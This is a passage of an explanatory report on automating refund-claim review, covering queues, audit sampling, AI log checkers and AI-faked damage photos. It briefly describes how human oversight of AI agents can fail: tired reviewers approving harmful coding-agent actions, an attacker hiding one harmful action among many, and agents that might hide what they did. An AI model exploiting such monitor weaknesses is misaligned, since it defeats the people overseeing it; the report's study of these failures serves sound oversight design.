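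Suppose a new product or a slightly stricter rule raises the number of exceptions by a quarter, to 2,500. Reviewing them now takes 500 hours, or 96% of the time available. The reviewers can still keep up on average, but claims don't arrive evenly and some take an hour. In a standard queueing model, with random arrivals and reviews of varying length, the average wait before someone opens a claim rises from about seven minutes of working time to about 71. Above 2,600 exceptions, the reviewers can't keep up even on average, and at 2,700 the backlog grows by 100 claims a month.

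The retailer can estimate waits from its own figures with Little's law, a theorem that the mathematician and management researcher John Little proved in 1961 and revisited in *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* (2011):

claims in the queue = claims arriving per day × average days in the queue

If 300 claims are waiting and 100 arrive and leave each day, the average wait is three days. This calculation, known as Little's law, holds for long-run averages in a stable queue, so it would mislead in a month when the backlog is growing. It also doesn't show how waits vary between claims. With the same 300 claims in the queue, every claim might wait three days, or 90 of each day's claims might wait one day and the other ten might wait 21 days.

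*QUEST* (2021) describes how Facebook used simulation to plan staffing for its content reviewers. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (2024) accounts for delay in the routing rule itself, because each case sent to a person makes others wait. Under this approach, the best rule depends on how long the queue is. A retailer might accept this for small refunds, but in a benefits office it would mean that whether a person reviews an application depends on how busy the office is that week.

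Staff shortages can affect the rules in less deliberate ways. The National Audit Office found that staffing issues contributed to one of the errors in HMRC's programme, according to Dunton's (2026) *HMRC ‘must learn lessons’ from botched crackdown on Child Benefit fraud*.

The order of work also matters when staff can't review everything. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 720 AI answers, half of them wrong, with capacity to review 144. Ranking answers by their risk of being wrong captured about 43 errors that the available evidence could correct. When the ranking also considered how correctable and how serious an error was, it captured about 102. The researchers planted the errors, and no people reviewed them. The second ranking left unreviewed every answer that overstated the scope of its evidence, because those errors are hard to fix. An agency that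 worked this way could leave applicants with the most difficult cases waiting indefinitely, so it would also need a maximum wait.

### How much review is too much

Turan (2026) argues in *Oversight Has a Capacity* that sending more doubtful cases to people can make a system less safe, because tired reviewers approve things they would have stopped earlier in the day.

Turan assembled 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, many of them deliberately ambiguous, and had three language models label each one as safe, needing approval or forbidden. The models played cautious, pragmatic and strict reviewers. Their agreement was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. One labelled 87 actions safe and another only 45. Because the reviewers were models, the figure doesn't measure human disagreement. On a similar scale, the two blind reviewers who agreed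 on 92% of the retailer's claims would score about 0.69.

Turan then simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews and becomes less reliable with each one after that. When 64% of the actions went to this reviewer, 42% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 57% when all the actions did. For a reviewer who makes no mistakes in the first 50 reviews, the best share to send was 72%. An attacker could exploit this decline in reliability by hiding one harmful action among dozens of harmless ones. At the retailer, a fraud ring could file many small, odd-looking claims before a large one.

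Turan acknowledges that these results follow from the assumption that reviewers tire in this way. They show that too much escalation could be harmful, but not how much is too much for a particular retailer. A retailer could find out by placing seeded errors early and late in reviewers' shifts and comparing the catch rates. Turan also limits the argument to judgements with no objective answer. Most refund claims have an objective answer, so the disagreement matters mainly for claims that the policy leaves unclear.

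### What reviewers need to see

A reviewer can also miss an error because the screen leaves out the evidence. Suppose a customer asks for $60 for a cracked lamp, and the retailer has already sent her a free replacement. The refund looks correct if the screen shows only the current request.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested screens for cases like this. In one example, a user lets an agent send an auditor only summary totals. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file but doesn't mention that it built the file from the raw invoices. Eighty volunteers each used one of four screens and made 12 decisions. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions.

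| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the evidence, and the benefit of organising it is less certain. After adjustment, the organised screen reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the full log, but the plausible range ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. When violations depended on several linked steps, people approved seven of 30 unsafe requests with either screen.

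Hossain and colleagues did not register their analysis in advance, and only 20 people used each screen. Half of the volunteers' requests were also unsafe, so they expected trouble more than refund reviewers would. Reviewers who rarely see a bad claim might read the same evidence less carefully.

The design is still a sensible starting point for the retailer. Its screen would quote the policy that applied on the date of purchase and show the exact amount and card. A single sentence would state the effect, such as "This would refund $60 for an order that has already received a free replacement". The reviewer could open the record behind that sentence, and the screen would flag any missing record. Like the researchers' screen, the sentence should state facts without recommending an outcome. A false summary could mislead the reviewer as easily as a wrong recommendation, so the retailer should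 include false summaries among its seeded errors.

Reviewers might not need to check everything. In *When Should Humans Step In?*, Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) predicted the scores of scientific papers from AI assessments of ten aspects, such as originality and clarity. Adding human judgements on three well-chosen aspects worked almost as well as adding them on all ten. The most useful aspects were those where human judgements varied in ways the AI did not track and affected the score. A language model extracted the human judgements from old reviews, so the study did not test people at work.

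The retailer could similarly ask a reviewer only whether the photograph shows damage in transit. That would save time, but someone who sees only the photograph can't tell if the system retrieved the wrong order. In the UK, a reviewer who considers only part of the relevant data also might not count as meaningfully involved in the decision.

### What the queue reveals

The retailer can use the queue to monitor its system if it records why each claim arrived, how long it waited and what the reviewer decided. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for people and AI agents working together, recommends tracking how often an agent declines to act. A high rate may point to missing tools, unclear policies or badly set limits. For example, if 40 claims in a week conflict with the same courier's records, the retailer can repair that courier's data feed instead of resolving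 each dispute separately.

The age of the oldest claims shows delays that an average hides. The retailer should also check how claims leave the queue. In one of CHAP's examples, an agent asks a person a question and uses a default answer if nobody replies in time. If the retailer approved or refused claims by default after a week, the queue would look under control even as staff reviewed a shrinking share of the claims.

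The overrule rate, the share of recommendations that reviewers change, is most informative when calculated separately for each routing rule. If reviewers clear three-quarters of the customers the fraud rule flags, the rule is mostly stopping honest people. If they change almost nothing, the rule may be too cautious, or reviewers may have stopped checking the cases. Blind review of some of those claims would show which is true.

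A shrinking queue is just as ambiguous. Suppose the retailer records one main reason for each claim:

| Reason | March | April |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed denial | 1,500 | 1,480 |
| Low confidence | 250 | 240 |
| Missing or conflicting evidence | 150 | 5 |
| Other reasons | 100 | 95 |
| Total | 2,000 | 1,820 |

Almost all of the 9% drop in cases sent to a person comes from a single rule, though the change in the total could look like normal variation. The courier may have fixed its scanners, so fewer records conflict. Or it may have renamed a data field, so the system no longer compares the records and pays those claims automatically. Either change would produce the same table, and the renamed field would also cut costs and shorten waits.

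When fewer claims are stopped for conflicts, the retailer can check whether the rule still works by running old claims with known conflicts through the current rules, with payments switched off. If the system no longer stops them, the rule is broken. A drop in low-confidence claims needs a different test, because a new version of the model may produce higher confidence scores without being more accurate. The retailer would have to check the newly automated claims against reference answers.

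## Sampled logs: checking decisions no person reviewed

The retailer's system now pays 8,000 claims a month that nobody reviews, and sends proposed denials to the exception queue. If the share of wrong payments rose from 1% to 5%, the retailer would still see 8,000 completed refunds and few complaints.

### The selective labels problem

When staff reviewed every claim, the retailer could check each recommendation against a human decision. Once it stopped the reviews, it no longer had the information it needed to tell whether stopping them was right. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because earlier decisions determine which cases get a known answer, or label.

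*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses bail to illustrate the problem of testing a tool only on cases with observed outcomes. A court can observe whether a defendant returns for trial only if a judge released him, so a risk tool tested on released defendants has been tested only on people judges already trusted. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that the judge may also have known something that isn't in the file. Two defendants with the same file may therefore carry different risks.

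The retailer's known answers are also selective, because they come from exceptions and appeals. Neither group resembles the 8,000 claims that the system pays without human review.

Manapat's *Counterfactual evaluation of machine learning models*, a talk about fraud detection at the payments company Stripe, proposes one remedy, which is to add randomness to the live system. For example, the system could let through a few randomly chosen payments that the model would have blocked, to see whether they turn out to be fraudulent.

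Refunds are easier to test, because whether the lamp claim was valid depends on the policy and on what happened to the lamp. A reviewer can usually work that out afterwards, so the retailer can check a random sample of claims without changing how claims are decided. This works only if the retailer kept the records.

### What the log must hold

| Record | What a checker can use it to establish |
|---|---|
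| Inputs: the customer's message, photograph and amount claimed | Whether the system read the claim correctly |
| Versions of the policy, model, instructions and thresholds | Which rules applied, and which other claims the same version decided |
| Evidence: the order, delivery and refund records as they stood at the time | Whether the error came from bad data or from a bad judgement |
| Tool calls: each action with its amount, recipient and result | Whether $60 went to the right card, and only once |
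| Messages to and from the customer | Whether the system offered a replacement and gave correct information |
| Outcome: the decision, confidence score and payment confirmation | Whether the approved refund reached the customer |
| Later events: complaints, reversals, repeat claims and courier findings | Whether new facts contradict the decision |

The log has to store a copy of the evidence, because a live database changes. If the courier corrects a delivery record in May, someone checking a March claim against the live database would see information that the system never had. The checker needs the copy to judge whether the system reasoned well, and the corrected record to judge whether the outcome was right.

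Small faults in a log can change the count of errors. *Write Once, Check Many* (Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues, 2026) describes scripts written to find rule violations in 300 stored customer-service conversations from tau-bench. The scripts first matched each tool call to its result by ID, but most of the conversations reused IDs, so some completed actions were paired with unrelated results. When the scripts instead matched each call to the result that followed it, the number of conversations with charges or refunds above $100 rose from 64 to 79.

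No checker can make up for evidence missing from the log. Gan and colleagues asked AI judges to assess software repairs whose success depended on tests that were not in the record, and neither their own trained judge nor the leading commercial models could do it reliably. A person reviewing a refund log without the courier's scan would have the same difficulty.

A complete log also contains photographs, addresses and payment details, so the retailer should restrict who can open it and delete records once the periods for appeals and audits have passed. A public body will need the same records for other duties. Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision Making Better Practice Guide* (2025) covers audit alongside statements of reasons, reviews of decisions and remediation.

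### Weighting the checked claims

A simple random sample gives each of the 8,000 claims the same chance of being checked. A stratified sample divides the claims into groups, called strata, and draws at random within each. A risk-weighted sample gives a claim a higher chance if its amount is large or its confidence score is low. All three can produce a fair estimate of the error rate if every claim has a chance above zero and the log records that chance.

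Suppose a monitoring program flags 400 of the paid claims, for example because the same customer claimed again within two weeks. Staff check all 400 and find 20 wrong. They also check a random 2% of the other 7,600, which is 152 claims, and find one wrong. Each of those 152 claims stands for 50, so the estimated total is:

(20 × 1) + (1 × 50) = 70 errors

The estimated 70 errors are 0.9% of the 8,000 claims. The raw error rate is 3.8% (21 errors in 552 checks). Flagged claims make up 72% of the checks but only 5% of the automated claims, so applying the raw rate to the whole month would give about 300 errors instead of 70.

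The estimate of 70 is itself shaky, because one error more or less among the 152 claims would move it to 120 or 20. Allowing for chance, the total could be as high as about 250. The retailer could get a firmer estimate from the same number of checks, but it would find fewer of the wrong payments:

| Which 552 claims staff check | Wrong claims they find | Typical error in the estimated total |
|---|---|---|
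| All 400 flagged claims and 152 others | 21 | ±49 |
| 200 flagged claims and 352 others | About 12 | ±32 |
| 552 at random from all 8,000 | About 5 | ±31 |

These figures assume that 20 of the flagged claims and 50 of the others are wrong. Checking every flagged claim makes sense if the retailer can act on what it finds, for example by blocking a fraudster's account, but it is a poor use of time if the purpose is to learn the error rate.

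Stratifying can also make an estimate worse. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) simulated audits of GPT-5.5's answers to exam questions, knowing that 80.5% of the answers were right. They grouped the answers by the model's stated confidence and checked 200. The estimate was typically off by 4.6 percentage points when they checked equal numbers from each group, and by 2.5 when they checked each group in proportion to its size. A simple random sample of 200 would have been off by about 2.8. The equal split did worse than that because most answers fell in one high-confidence group and it checked too few of them.

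Choi and colleagues used the stated confidence only to sort the answers, so although it was often wrong, it did not bias the estimates. The retailer can likewise sort claims by a confidence score it doesn't trust, but if it checked only the low-confidence claims, it would miss the errors among the high-confidence ones.

Suppose a risk-weighted sample selects refunds for checking with a probability proportional to their amount, so that a $900 refund has a 30% chance of being checked and a $15 refund has a 0.5% chance. An error found in the $900 refund then represents about three errors, while one found in the $15 refund represents 200, but each adds the same $3,000 to the estimated loss ($900 ÷ 0.3 and $15 ÷ 0.005). This design therefore gives a good estimate of the money lost but a poor estimate of the number of errors. A benefits agency that cares about how many people it has wronged should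 not base the probability of a check on the amount alone.

### Errors concentrated in a small group

A random sample can miss a serious fault if the fault affects few claims. Suppose the retailer starts using a new courier for 1% of its parcels, and the system misreads that courier's records and gets half of those claims wrong. That is 40 wrong decisions among the 8,000, or 0.5%. The chance that 200 random audits include at least one of them is:

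1 − (1 − 0.005)^200 ≈ 63%

So there is more than a one-in-three chance that the audits find no errors. A single error will look like an isolated mistake, and the chance of finding two or more is about 26%.

If the retailer had sampled the new courier's cases as a separate stratum, five checks would have had a 97% chance of including an error. It should do the same for anything that has recently changed, such as a courier, a product line, a language or a policy. Five checks can reveal a fault this severe, but they can't show that a group's error rate is low.

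The retailer can't name every group of claims in advance. When an audit finds an error, someone should therefore search the log for other claims that share its features, such as courier, software version or reason code, and check a few of them. This search is possible only if the log records those features as well as the final decisions.

### Evidence age

Audit results describe past decisions, and some arrive late. For example, a courier may take three weeks to trace a parcel that a customer reported missing. By the time the results arrive, the model, the customers or the fraudsters may have changed.

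Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, builds this delay into the decision to automate. The framework, published in August 2026, starts with a model that gives each transaction a fraud score. Low scores can lead to automatic approval, high scores to automatic blocking, and the rest go to an analyst. The organisation audits transactions at random with a known probability. Before it automates a range of scores, it takes the audits whose results have arrived, calculates an upper bound on the error rate, and adds an allowance for how much that rate could have risen since:

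upper bound + (allowance per period × average age of the audits) ≤ limit

If the sum exceeds the limit, analysts keep those cases. Suppose the retailer's limit is 2%, its audits give an upper bound of 1.4%, and it allows for a rise of 0.05 percentage points a week. When the audits are six weeks old on average, the sum is 1.7% and automation can continue. At 14 weeks the sum is 2.1%, and the cases go back to analysts even though nobody has found a new error.

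Pooling more weeks of audits lowers the upper bound but raises the average age. With a three-week delay and 12 weeks of audits, the average age is 8.5 weeks. Deng recommends that the organisation choose the number of weeks before it looks at the errors.

Deng also proves that past labels alone cannot certify the current risk. Two retailers could have identical logs up to this morning, yet every automated decision made today could be right at the first and wrong at the second, because a fraud ring targeting the second learned overnight how to fake the photographs. Any rule based on those logs must make the same choice for both retailers, so it can't guarantee a low error rate at each. Checking for a shift in the scores would not reliably detect the fraud either, as the faked claims could score exactly like honest ones.

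Audits are still useful, but the proof shows that any guarantee about today needs an assumption about how fast the error rate can change. The allowance makes that assumption explicit. Management has to judge how large it should be, and the results depend heavily on that judgement. In one set of simulations where the true risk was slightly above the limit, the method wrongly approved automation at most 4% of the time with the correct allowance, up to 61% of the time with half that allowance, and almost always with none. Setting the allowance 50% too high nearly eliminated wrong approvals, but the method then also rejected almost all the safe cases.

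### Results on three sets of fraud data

Deng tested the framework on past transactions from three public datasets: online payments (IEEE-CIS), two days of European card payments (ULB-Worldline) and Bitcoin transactions (Elliptic++).

| | Online payments | Card payments | Bitcoin transactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on fraud among automatic approvals | 2% | 0.1% | 2% |
| Audit rate | 10% | 20% | 30% |
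| Decided automatically | 84.4% | 67.4% | 81.3% |
| Seen by a person, including audits | 24.1% | 46.0% | 43.1% |
| Actual fraud among automatic approvals | 1.38% | 0.013% | 1.93% |

The automated share and the reviewed share add up to more than 100% because people also audit some of the automated decisions. In the Bitcoin data, the system decided more than four-fifths of transactions alone, and people had to look at 43% of all transactions.

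In one day's record for the online payments, for example, Deng had 6,643 audits with an average age of about 15 days, and 85 of them had found fraud. The upper bound was 1.906%, just under the 2% limit. The system approved 2,777 payments and left 490 to analysts, who also audited 308 of the approvals. Analysts therefore reviewed 798 of the 3,267 payments. The full data later showed that 41 of the automatic approvals, or 1.48%, were fraudulent.

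That calculation and all the results in the table used an allowance of zero. The same score threshold would have failed if Deng had allowed for a rise of more than about 0.006 percentage points a day. When the allowance per period was 2.5% of the limit (0.05 points a day for online payments), the automated share fell to 5.4% for online and card payments and to 59.5% for Bitcoin. At 10% of the limit, nothing in the three datasets qualified for automation. The high automation rates therefore depend on assuming that fraud does not change.

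For online payments, raising the audit rate from 5% to 10% reduced the share of transactions that people saw from 27.0% to 23.2%, but the share rose to 29.5% at a 20% audit rate and 37.6% at 30%. With too few audits, the framework lacked the evidence to automate some transactions, so analysts had to decide them, while too many made the audits themselves the main burden. Slow results also reduced automation. In the Bitcoin data, at a 20% audit rate, the automated share fell from 75.3% with immediate results to 42.4% when results took seven periods.

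In the median hour, people reviewed 35% of card payments, but in at least one hour in 20 they had to review all of them. The limit applies to the number of frauds, not their value. Among automatically approved card payments, the fraudulent share was about three times higher by value than by number.

Deng simulated the audits. The public datasets already contain an answer for every transaction used, so Deng hid the answers and revealed a random selection after a set delay. No analyst reviewed the transactions, and every simulated audit gave the correct answer. The results show how the calculation behaves when its assumptions hold, but not how much an organisation would save or whether tired auditors would miss fraud.

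Deng predicted that an allowance of 10% of the limit would also stop all automation in a separate test on synthetic bank-account applications, but 99.2% of applications remained automated because the audits were recent and the upper bounds were far below the limits. An organisation therefore can't copy a cut-off from someone else's data.

### Total review hours after automation

The retailer also has to count its audits as review work. Each audit takes 12 minutes because it is a blind review from the original records, so the month's 552 audits take about 110 hours. With the 400 hours for the exception queue, the total is about 510 hours, compared with 667 when staff reviewed everything.

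Automating 80% of the claims has reduced review time by only 23%. At $30 an hour, this saves about $4,700 a month, not the $8,000 estimated from the queue figures alone. If two people independently checked each audited claim, total review time would rise to about 621 hours and most of the saving would disappear. With one person per audit, review time would return to 667 hours at about 1,330 audits a month, or one in six automated claims.

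The retailer could cut the cost by checking fewer of the flagged claims, or by using a second auditor only when the first disagrees with the system. The second option would miss errors that the first auditor overlooked, so the second auditor also needs to check some cases where the first agrees with the system.

Larger organisations have an advantage because the precision of a random sample depends mainly on how many claims people check and very little on the total number of claims. A retailer with ten times the volume would need about 4,000 hours to review its queue, but 552 random audits would estimate its error rate about as precisely as they do for the smaller shop. Its total hours would be 38% below full review. At a small benefits office, adequate audits might take as long as reviewing every case.

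Audits also need the same staff who handle exceptions. The retailer's four reviewers have 520 hours a month, so 510 hours of work would leave almost no slack. Managers can postpone audits until a quiet day so that reviewers can answer waiting customers first. But if they keep doing so, the evidence gets older while the system continues to pay claims.

### AI systems that check logs

An AI system could read all 8,000 records for much less than human reviewers would cost. Nagarajan and colleagues studied a way to do this when the rules might change later. One model, which isn't given the rules, writes a short factual account of each conversation, called a ledger. Another model then checks the ledger against one rule at a time. If the retailer's lawyers raise a new question in June, the retailer can use the ledgers to check March's decisions without having a model reread every conversation.

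The checker gives each record a suspicion score. In the results below, 0.5 means the scores are no better than guessing, and 1 means every record that broke the rule scored higher than every record that did not.

| What the checking model read (tau-bench records) | Seven rules about single actions | Total charges or refunds above $100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ledger, small model | 0.938 | 0.666 |
| Full conversation, same small model | 0.830 | 0.703 |
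| Full conversation, larger model | 0.929 | 0.810 |
| List of actions extracted by a script, small model | 0.963 | 0.490 |

For rules about one action, such as a ban on cancelling an order, the small model did better with the ledger than with the full conversation, and checking all seven rules took less than half as much text processing. The script's list did best, though the comparison favours it because it included details of tool calls that were missing from half of the conversations the models read.

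The $100 rule is closest to what a retailer would want to check, and the ledger did poorly on it. The checker had to find several amounts and add them up. Ordinary software can do that exactly if the log stores each amount in its own field, and Nagarajan and colleagues used such scripts to establish the correct answers. The retailer should use code to check totals, duplicate payments and deadlines, and use the AI checker only for questions that require interpreting text, such as whether the system promised something the policy doesn't allow.

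Ledgers also failed when they left out who had done something. In a set of telecom conversations, customers could change some settings themselves, but one rule barred the agent from turning on international roaming. In 14 conversations that complied with this rule, the ledger mentioned a roaming change made by the customer without saying who made it. The checker wrongly flagged 12 of these, but none of the other 247 compliant conversations.

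Nagarajan and colleagues advise organisations to keep the original records, because later checks will miss any fact left out of the ledger, and to have a person read those records before making a serious decision. They did not test agents that try to hide what they did. The tau-bench conversations came from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old models, and stronger checkers than the two in the table might do better. The study measured whether agents broke stated rules, but a refund that follows every rule in the log can still be wrong, for example if the photograph shows somebody else's lamp.

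### Calibrating an AI checker with human labels

The share of decisions that an AI checker flags is not the error rate, because it misses some errors and flags some correct decisions. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends measuring both faults on cases that a person and the AI have each judged, then correcting the result:

error rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (share of errors flagged − false-alarm rate)

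Suppose the checker reads all 8,000 claims and flags 294, or 3.675%. Human checks show that it flags 80% of wrong decisions and 3% of right ones. The corrected error rate is (3.675 − 3) ÷ (80 − 3), or about 0.9%, which is 70 wrong decisions. Only 56 of the 294 flagged claims were decided wrongly.

When errors are rare, the correction is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate. If the true rate were 2% instead of 3%, the same 294 flags would imply about 170 errors. The retailer would need many human labels to tell those two rates apart. Using this checker would require almost six times as many human labels as a simple random audit of the same precision, according to the formula Choi and colleagues derive.

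Their experiments support this. They had eight AI models judge one another's answers to text questions, which gave 56 pairings of a judge and a model. Calibrating the judge would have taken fewer human labels than auditing the answers directly in only six of these pairings, and in none on questions with images. A judge's overall accuracy was a poor guide to whether it would save labels, because a judge that accepts nearly everything is usually correct when most answers are right. Claude Sonnet 5 was right in 84% of its judgements about GPT-5.5, but calibrating it would have taken four times as many human labels as a direct audit.

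A safer method starts with the error rate that people found when they audited a random sample. The retailer then compares how often the AI flagged claims in that sample and in the whole log. If it flagged 3.0% of the sample and 3.7% of the log, the sample probably contained slightly too few errors, so the retailer raises its estimate by part of the difference. How large a part depends on how closely the AI's flags have tracked the human findings, and it shrinks towards zero if the AI is useless. In simulations, Fiedler (2026, *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*) found that a method of this kind gave reliable margins of error even when the AI judge was weak.

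The human sample has to include claims that the AI passed, or the retailer will never learn what the AI misses. The auditors should not see the AI's verdict before they decide. The retailer can still use the AI's flags to choose extra claims to check, as with the 400 flagged claims, if it weights the results.

The retailer also needs new human labels whenever it changes the refund system, the checker or the policy. Fiedler measured how well an AI judge separated right from wrong answers to biology questions, on a scale where 0 is useless and 1 is perfect. The judge scored 0.18 on one model's answers and 0.53 on another's. When Fiedler applied one model's calibration to both, a comparison on one subject confidently ranked the worse model first. A retailer that reused last year's calibration to compare its old system with a new one could make the same mistake.

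## Reducing review in steps and restoring it

The retailer's evidence covers only one version of its system, applying one policy to claims that customers submitted while a person was still checking them. Permission to skip review should be equally narrow. It should specify the types of claim it covers and the largest amount the system may pay, expire on a set date unless renewed, and be easy to withdraw.

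### A sequence for the retailer

Suppose the 8,000 claims that the system could pay without review consist of 4,000 under $30, averaging $15, and 4,000 between $30 and $200, averaging $75. Together they come to $360,000 a month, or about $12,000 a day. The retailer could hand them over in four steps, while a person continues to review every proposed denial:

| Step | Evidence needed to start | Most a sudden fault could cost | When to go back a step |
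|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Shadow mode | A fixed version of the system and a written interpretation of the policy | Nothing | Does not apply |
| 2. The system pays claims under $30, and staff check each payment by the end of the next day | At most 12 wrong approvals in 1,000 shadow-mode claims under $30 | $6,000 | More than 10 wrong approvals in a month's 550 random audits, or payments reach the daily cap |
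| 3. The limit rises to $200, with the same checks | At most 18 wrong approvals in 1,650 random audits over three months of step 2, and at most 12 in 1,000 shadow-mode claims between $30 and $200 | $36,000 | As in step 2 |
| 4. Random audits replace the check on each payment | At most 18 wrong approvals in 1,650 random audits over three months of step 3 | $36,000 | As in step 2 |

The retailer's limit here is 2% wrong approvals. Twelve errors in 1,000 claims give an upper bound on the error rate of just under 2%. Eighteen errors in 1,650 claims give an upper bound of about 1.6%, which leaves some room for the age of the audits. False alarms should be rare, because a system with a 0.9% error rate has only about a 1% chance of producing more than 10 errors in a month's audits.

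The cost of a sudden fault depends on how much the system can pay before anyone checks. In the table, the assumed daily cap is one and a half times normal payments, which is $3,000 in step 2 and $18,000 afterwards. Claims that would take the day's total over the cap wait for a person to review them. If staff check payments by the end of the next day, a fault can run for two days. If managers let the audits in step 4 wait two weeks, the same fault could cost up to $252,000.

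A slow fraud could cost more than a sudden fault. Suppose fraudsters discover the $200 limit and send 80 false claims a month for $190 each. The retailer would lose $15,200 a month, but the error rate would rise only to about 1.9%, so the audits in step 4 would have slightly less than an even chance of raising the alarm in any one month. There is about a 16% chance that the fraud goes undetected for three months and costs $45,600. The retailer can improve the chance of detection by auditing claims just below the limit as a separate group.

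The middle steps take 777 hours of staff time a month, compared with 667 when staff reviewed everything. The exception queue takes 400 hours, two-minute checks of the other 8,000 claims take 267, and the random audits take 110. Over six months the audits cost about $20,000, which the retailer recovers after a little over four months of step 4. During the middle steps, customers get their money sooner and the retailer learns how the system performs when its decisions take effect.

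A benefits agency could follow the same order, but it should measure the possible harm in households and months as well as money. If it wrongly approves a payment of $1,200 a month and nobody reviews the case until the annual renewal, the family may have to repay $14,400. The agency should therefore check automated approvals before the second payment goes out.

### Whether the error rate holds without review

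The sequence relies on an error rate that may have been low partly because human review deterred some fraud. To estimate how much it deterred, the retailer has to compare error rates before and after the change, allowing for differences in season and products. Sending a random tenth of claims to a person would not show this. Claimants don't know which group they are in, so if fraudsters learn that the shop usually pays automatically, their false claims will fall into both groups. The retailer should also look for a rise in claims just below the limit. If claims between $25 and $30 double while the rest stay level, customers may have worked out where the limit is.

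### Damage photographs made with AI

Claimants have already adapted to refund policies that rely on photographs. OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Images Used for E-Commerce Refund Fraud in China* (2025) records consumers using fake images and videos to exploit "refund only" rules, which let buyers get their money back and keep the goods. Lu reports in the South China Morning Post that sellers received such images around the Double 11 shopping festival in November. Some buyers had photographed fresh fruit and used an AI tool to make it look mouldy.

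Between October 2025 and January 2026, a man in Hengshan, a county in China's Hunan province, placed more than 100 online orders, mostly for durians and cherries. He used AI software to add mould and rot to photographs of the fruit, claimed refunds without returning it, and resold it. The goods were worth 16,070 yuan, or about $2,300. A court sentenced him to one year in prison and fined him 5,000 yuan, according to Soha's *Toàn bộ người dân một huyện bị cấm mua hàng online*, a Vietnamese account based on Chinese reports.

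The platform caught him by noticing that complaints from different accounts shared delivery addresses and contact details, not by studying his photographs. He had bought many verified accounts, and police found 75 phones at his home. His claims averaged about $23, below the retailer's first limit, and a reviewer who saw them one at a time might have approved them all.

One such person, filing about 25 claims a month as he did, would raise the retailer's rate of wrong approvals by about 0.3 percentage points. Eleven would add more than 3.3 wrong approvals per 100, the point at which automating approvals stops saving money if each one costs $60.

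Retailers elsewhere report smaller numbers. Modern Retail's *From Boll & Branch to Bogg, brands are battling a surge* describes a shopper who sent Boll & Branch, an American bedding company, photographs of torn sheets. The tear did not look like torn cotton, and one image carried an AI watermark. Staff asked to see the damage on a video call, and the shopper never replied. Bogg, which makes tote bags, sees such images only a couple of times a month. Media Drum World's *Shops face AI-faked photos of ‘broken’ goods in refund claims*, citing a BBC report, describes the owner of a small British ceramics firm who suspected a photograph of a smashed mug because the pieces would not have made a whole mug.

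These retailers can describe only the fakes they noticed, which are likely to be the clumsy ones. If a fake picture of a cracked lamp was convincing, the retailer would have paid the refund without knowing about the fraud, so these accounts are poor evidence of how common such fraud is or how often staff catch it.

### Where the industry figures come from

Much of the data on the trend comes from companies that sell fraud prevention. DCOD, a cybersecurity site, cites the magazine WIRED in reporting that claims with altered images have risen by more than 15% worldwide since the start of the year. Dataconomy's *retailers struggle to spot ai doctored images in refund requests* (2025) traces this figure to the chief executive of Forter, a fraud-prevention company, who spoke to WIRED. Forter is also the source for the statement in Retail Gazette's *Retailers face surge in AI-generated fake damage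 claims and refund scams* (2026) that such claims are the fastest-growing form of return abuse. The head of Yofi, another vendor, told Modern Retail that the problem had "exploded overnight".

Even if these vendors are right, a growth rate does not show what share of claims are false. A rise of 15% could take a retailer from 100 fake photographs to 115, or from 1,000 to 1,150.

General figures for refund fraud are not much easier to apply. Modern Retail cites an estimate by the National Retail Federation, a trade body, and Happy Returns, a returns company, that about 14% of all retail returns are fraudulent. That estimate covers much more than damage claims, and the fraud specialists Modern Retail interviewed did not think AI images were the most common technique. Media Drum World mentions research by Cifas, a British anti-fraud organisation, and the University of Portsmouth, in which one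 in 40 UK consumers admitted making a false refund claim. This is the share of people rather than claims, and some who made false claims will not have admitted it.

The retailer therefore can't take its fraud rate from published sources. It can use them to decide how large a rise in fraud its plan should withstand, and then measure the actual rise in its own audits.

### Reviewers can be fooled too

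The retailer should not necessarily have a reviewer check every photograph, because people may not recognise a good fake. Forter, which sells an alternative to human review, claims that people can no longer tell the difference. China Daily (2025) provides some independent support, describing a case in which a platform's service staff told a seller's family that they could not determine whether AI had made the images. A lawyer quoted by 肖 (2026) in *AI“图”谋不轨乱象频发，电商售后如何堵住漏洞？*, an article from the Chinese newspaper Workers' Daily, adds that platforms often compress uploaded pictures, which can erase the information needed to trace them.

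Recognising a fake may not be enough to prevent a refund either. The same article describes a clothes seller who listed the faults in a buyer's photograph. The buyer dropped the claim but filed it again the next day, and the platform granted the refund even though the seller had refused it.

Better evidence may help more than closer review. Hannah Marriott, a lecturer at Cardiff Business School quoted by Media Drum World, thinks the simplest fix is to ask for the item back. Staff can check a returned lamp for cracks, while a reviewer who sees only the photograph costs $2 and relies on the same false evidence as the software. A short video or a call is cheaper than a return, although video can also be faked. Dataconomy reports that Chinese police detained a buyer over an AI-generated video of dead crabs. The seller doubted the video because the crabs had the wrong number of legs.

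Requiring returns also has drawbacks. Practical Ecommerce explains that retailers refund without a return when shipping and inspection would cost more than the goods. According to DCOD, fraudsters choose cheap, perishable and fragile items for that reason, and the retailer would automate claims for those items first. Honest customers may also have thrown the item away, especially if it was broken glass. Browne Jacobson, a law firm, recommends safeguards such as returns and video but warns that customers may shop elsewhere if the policy is too burdensome (Leino, 2025, in *The Rise Of AI-generated Damage Claims*).

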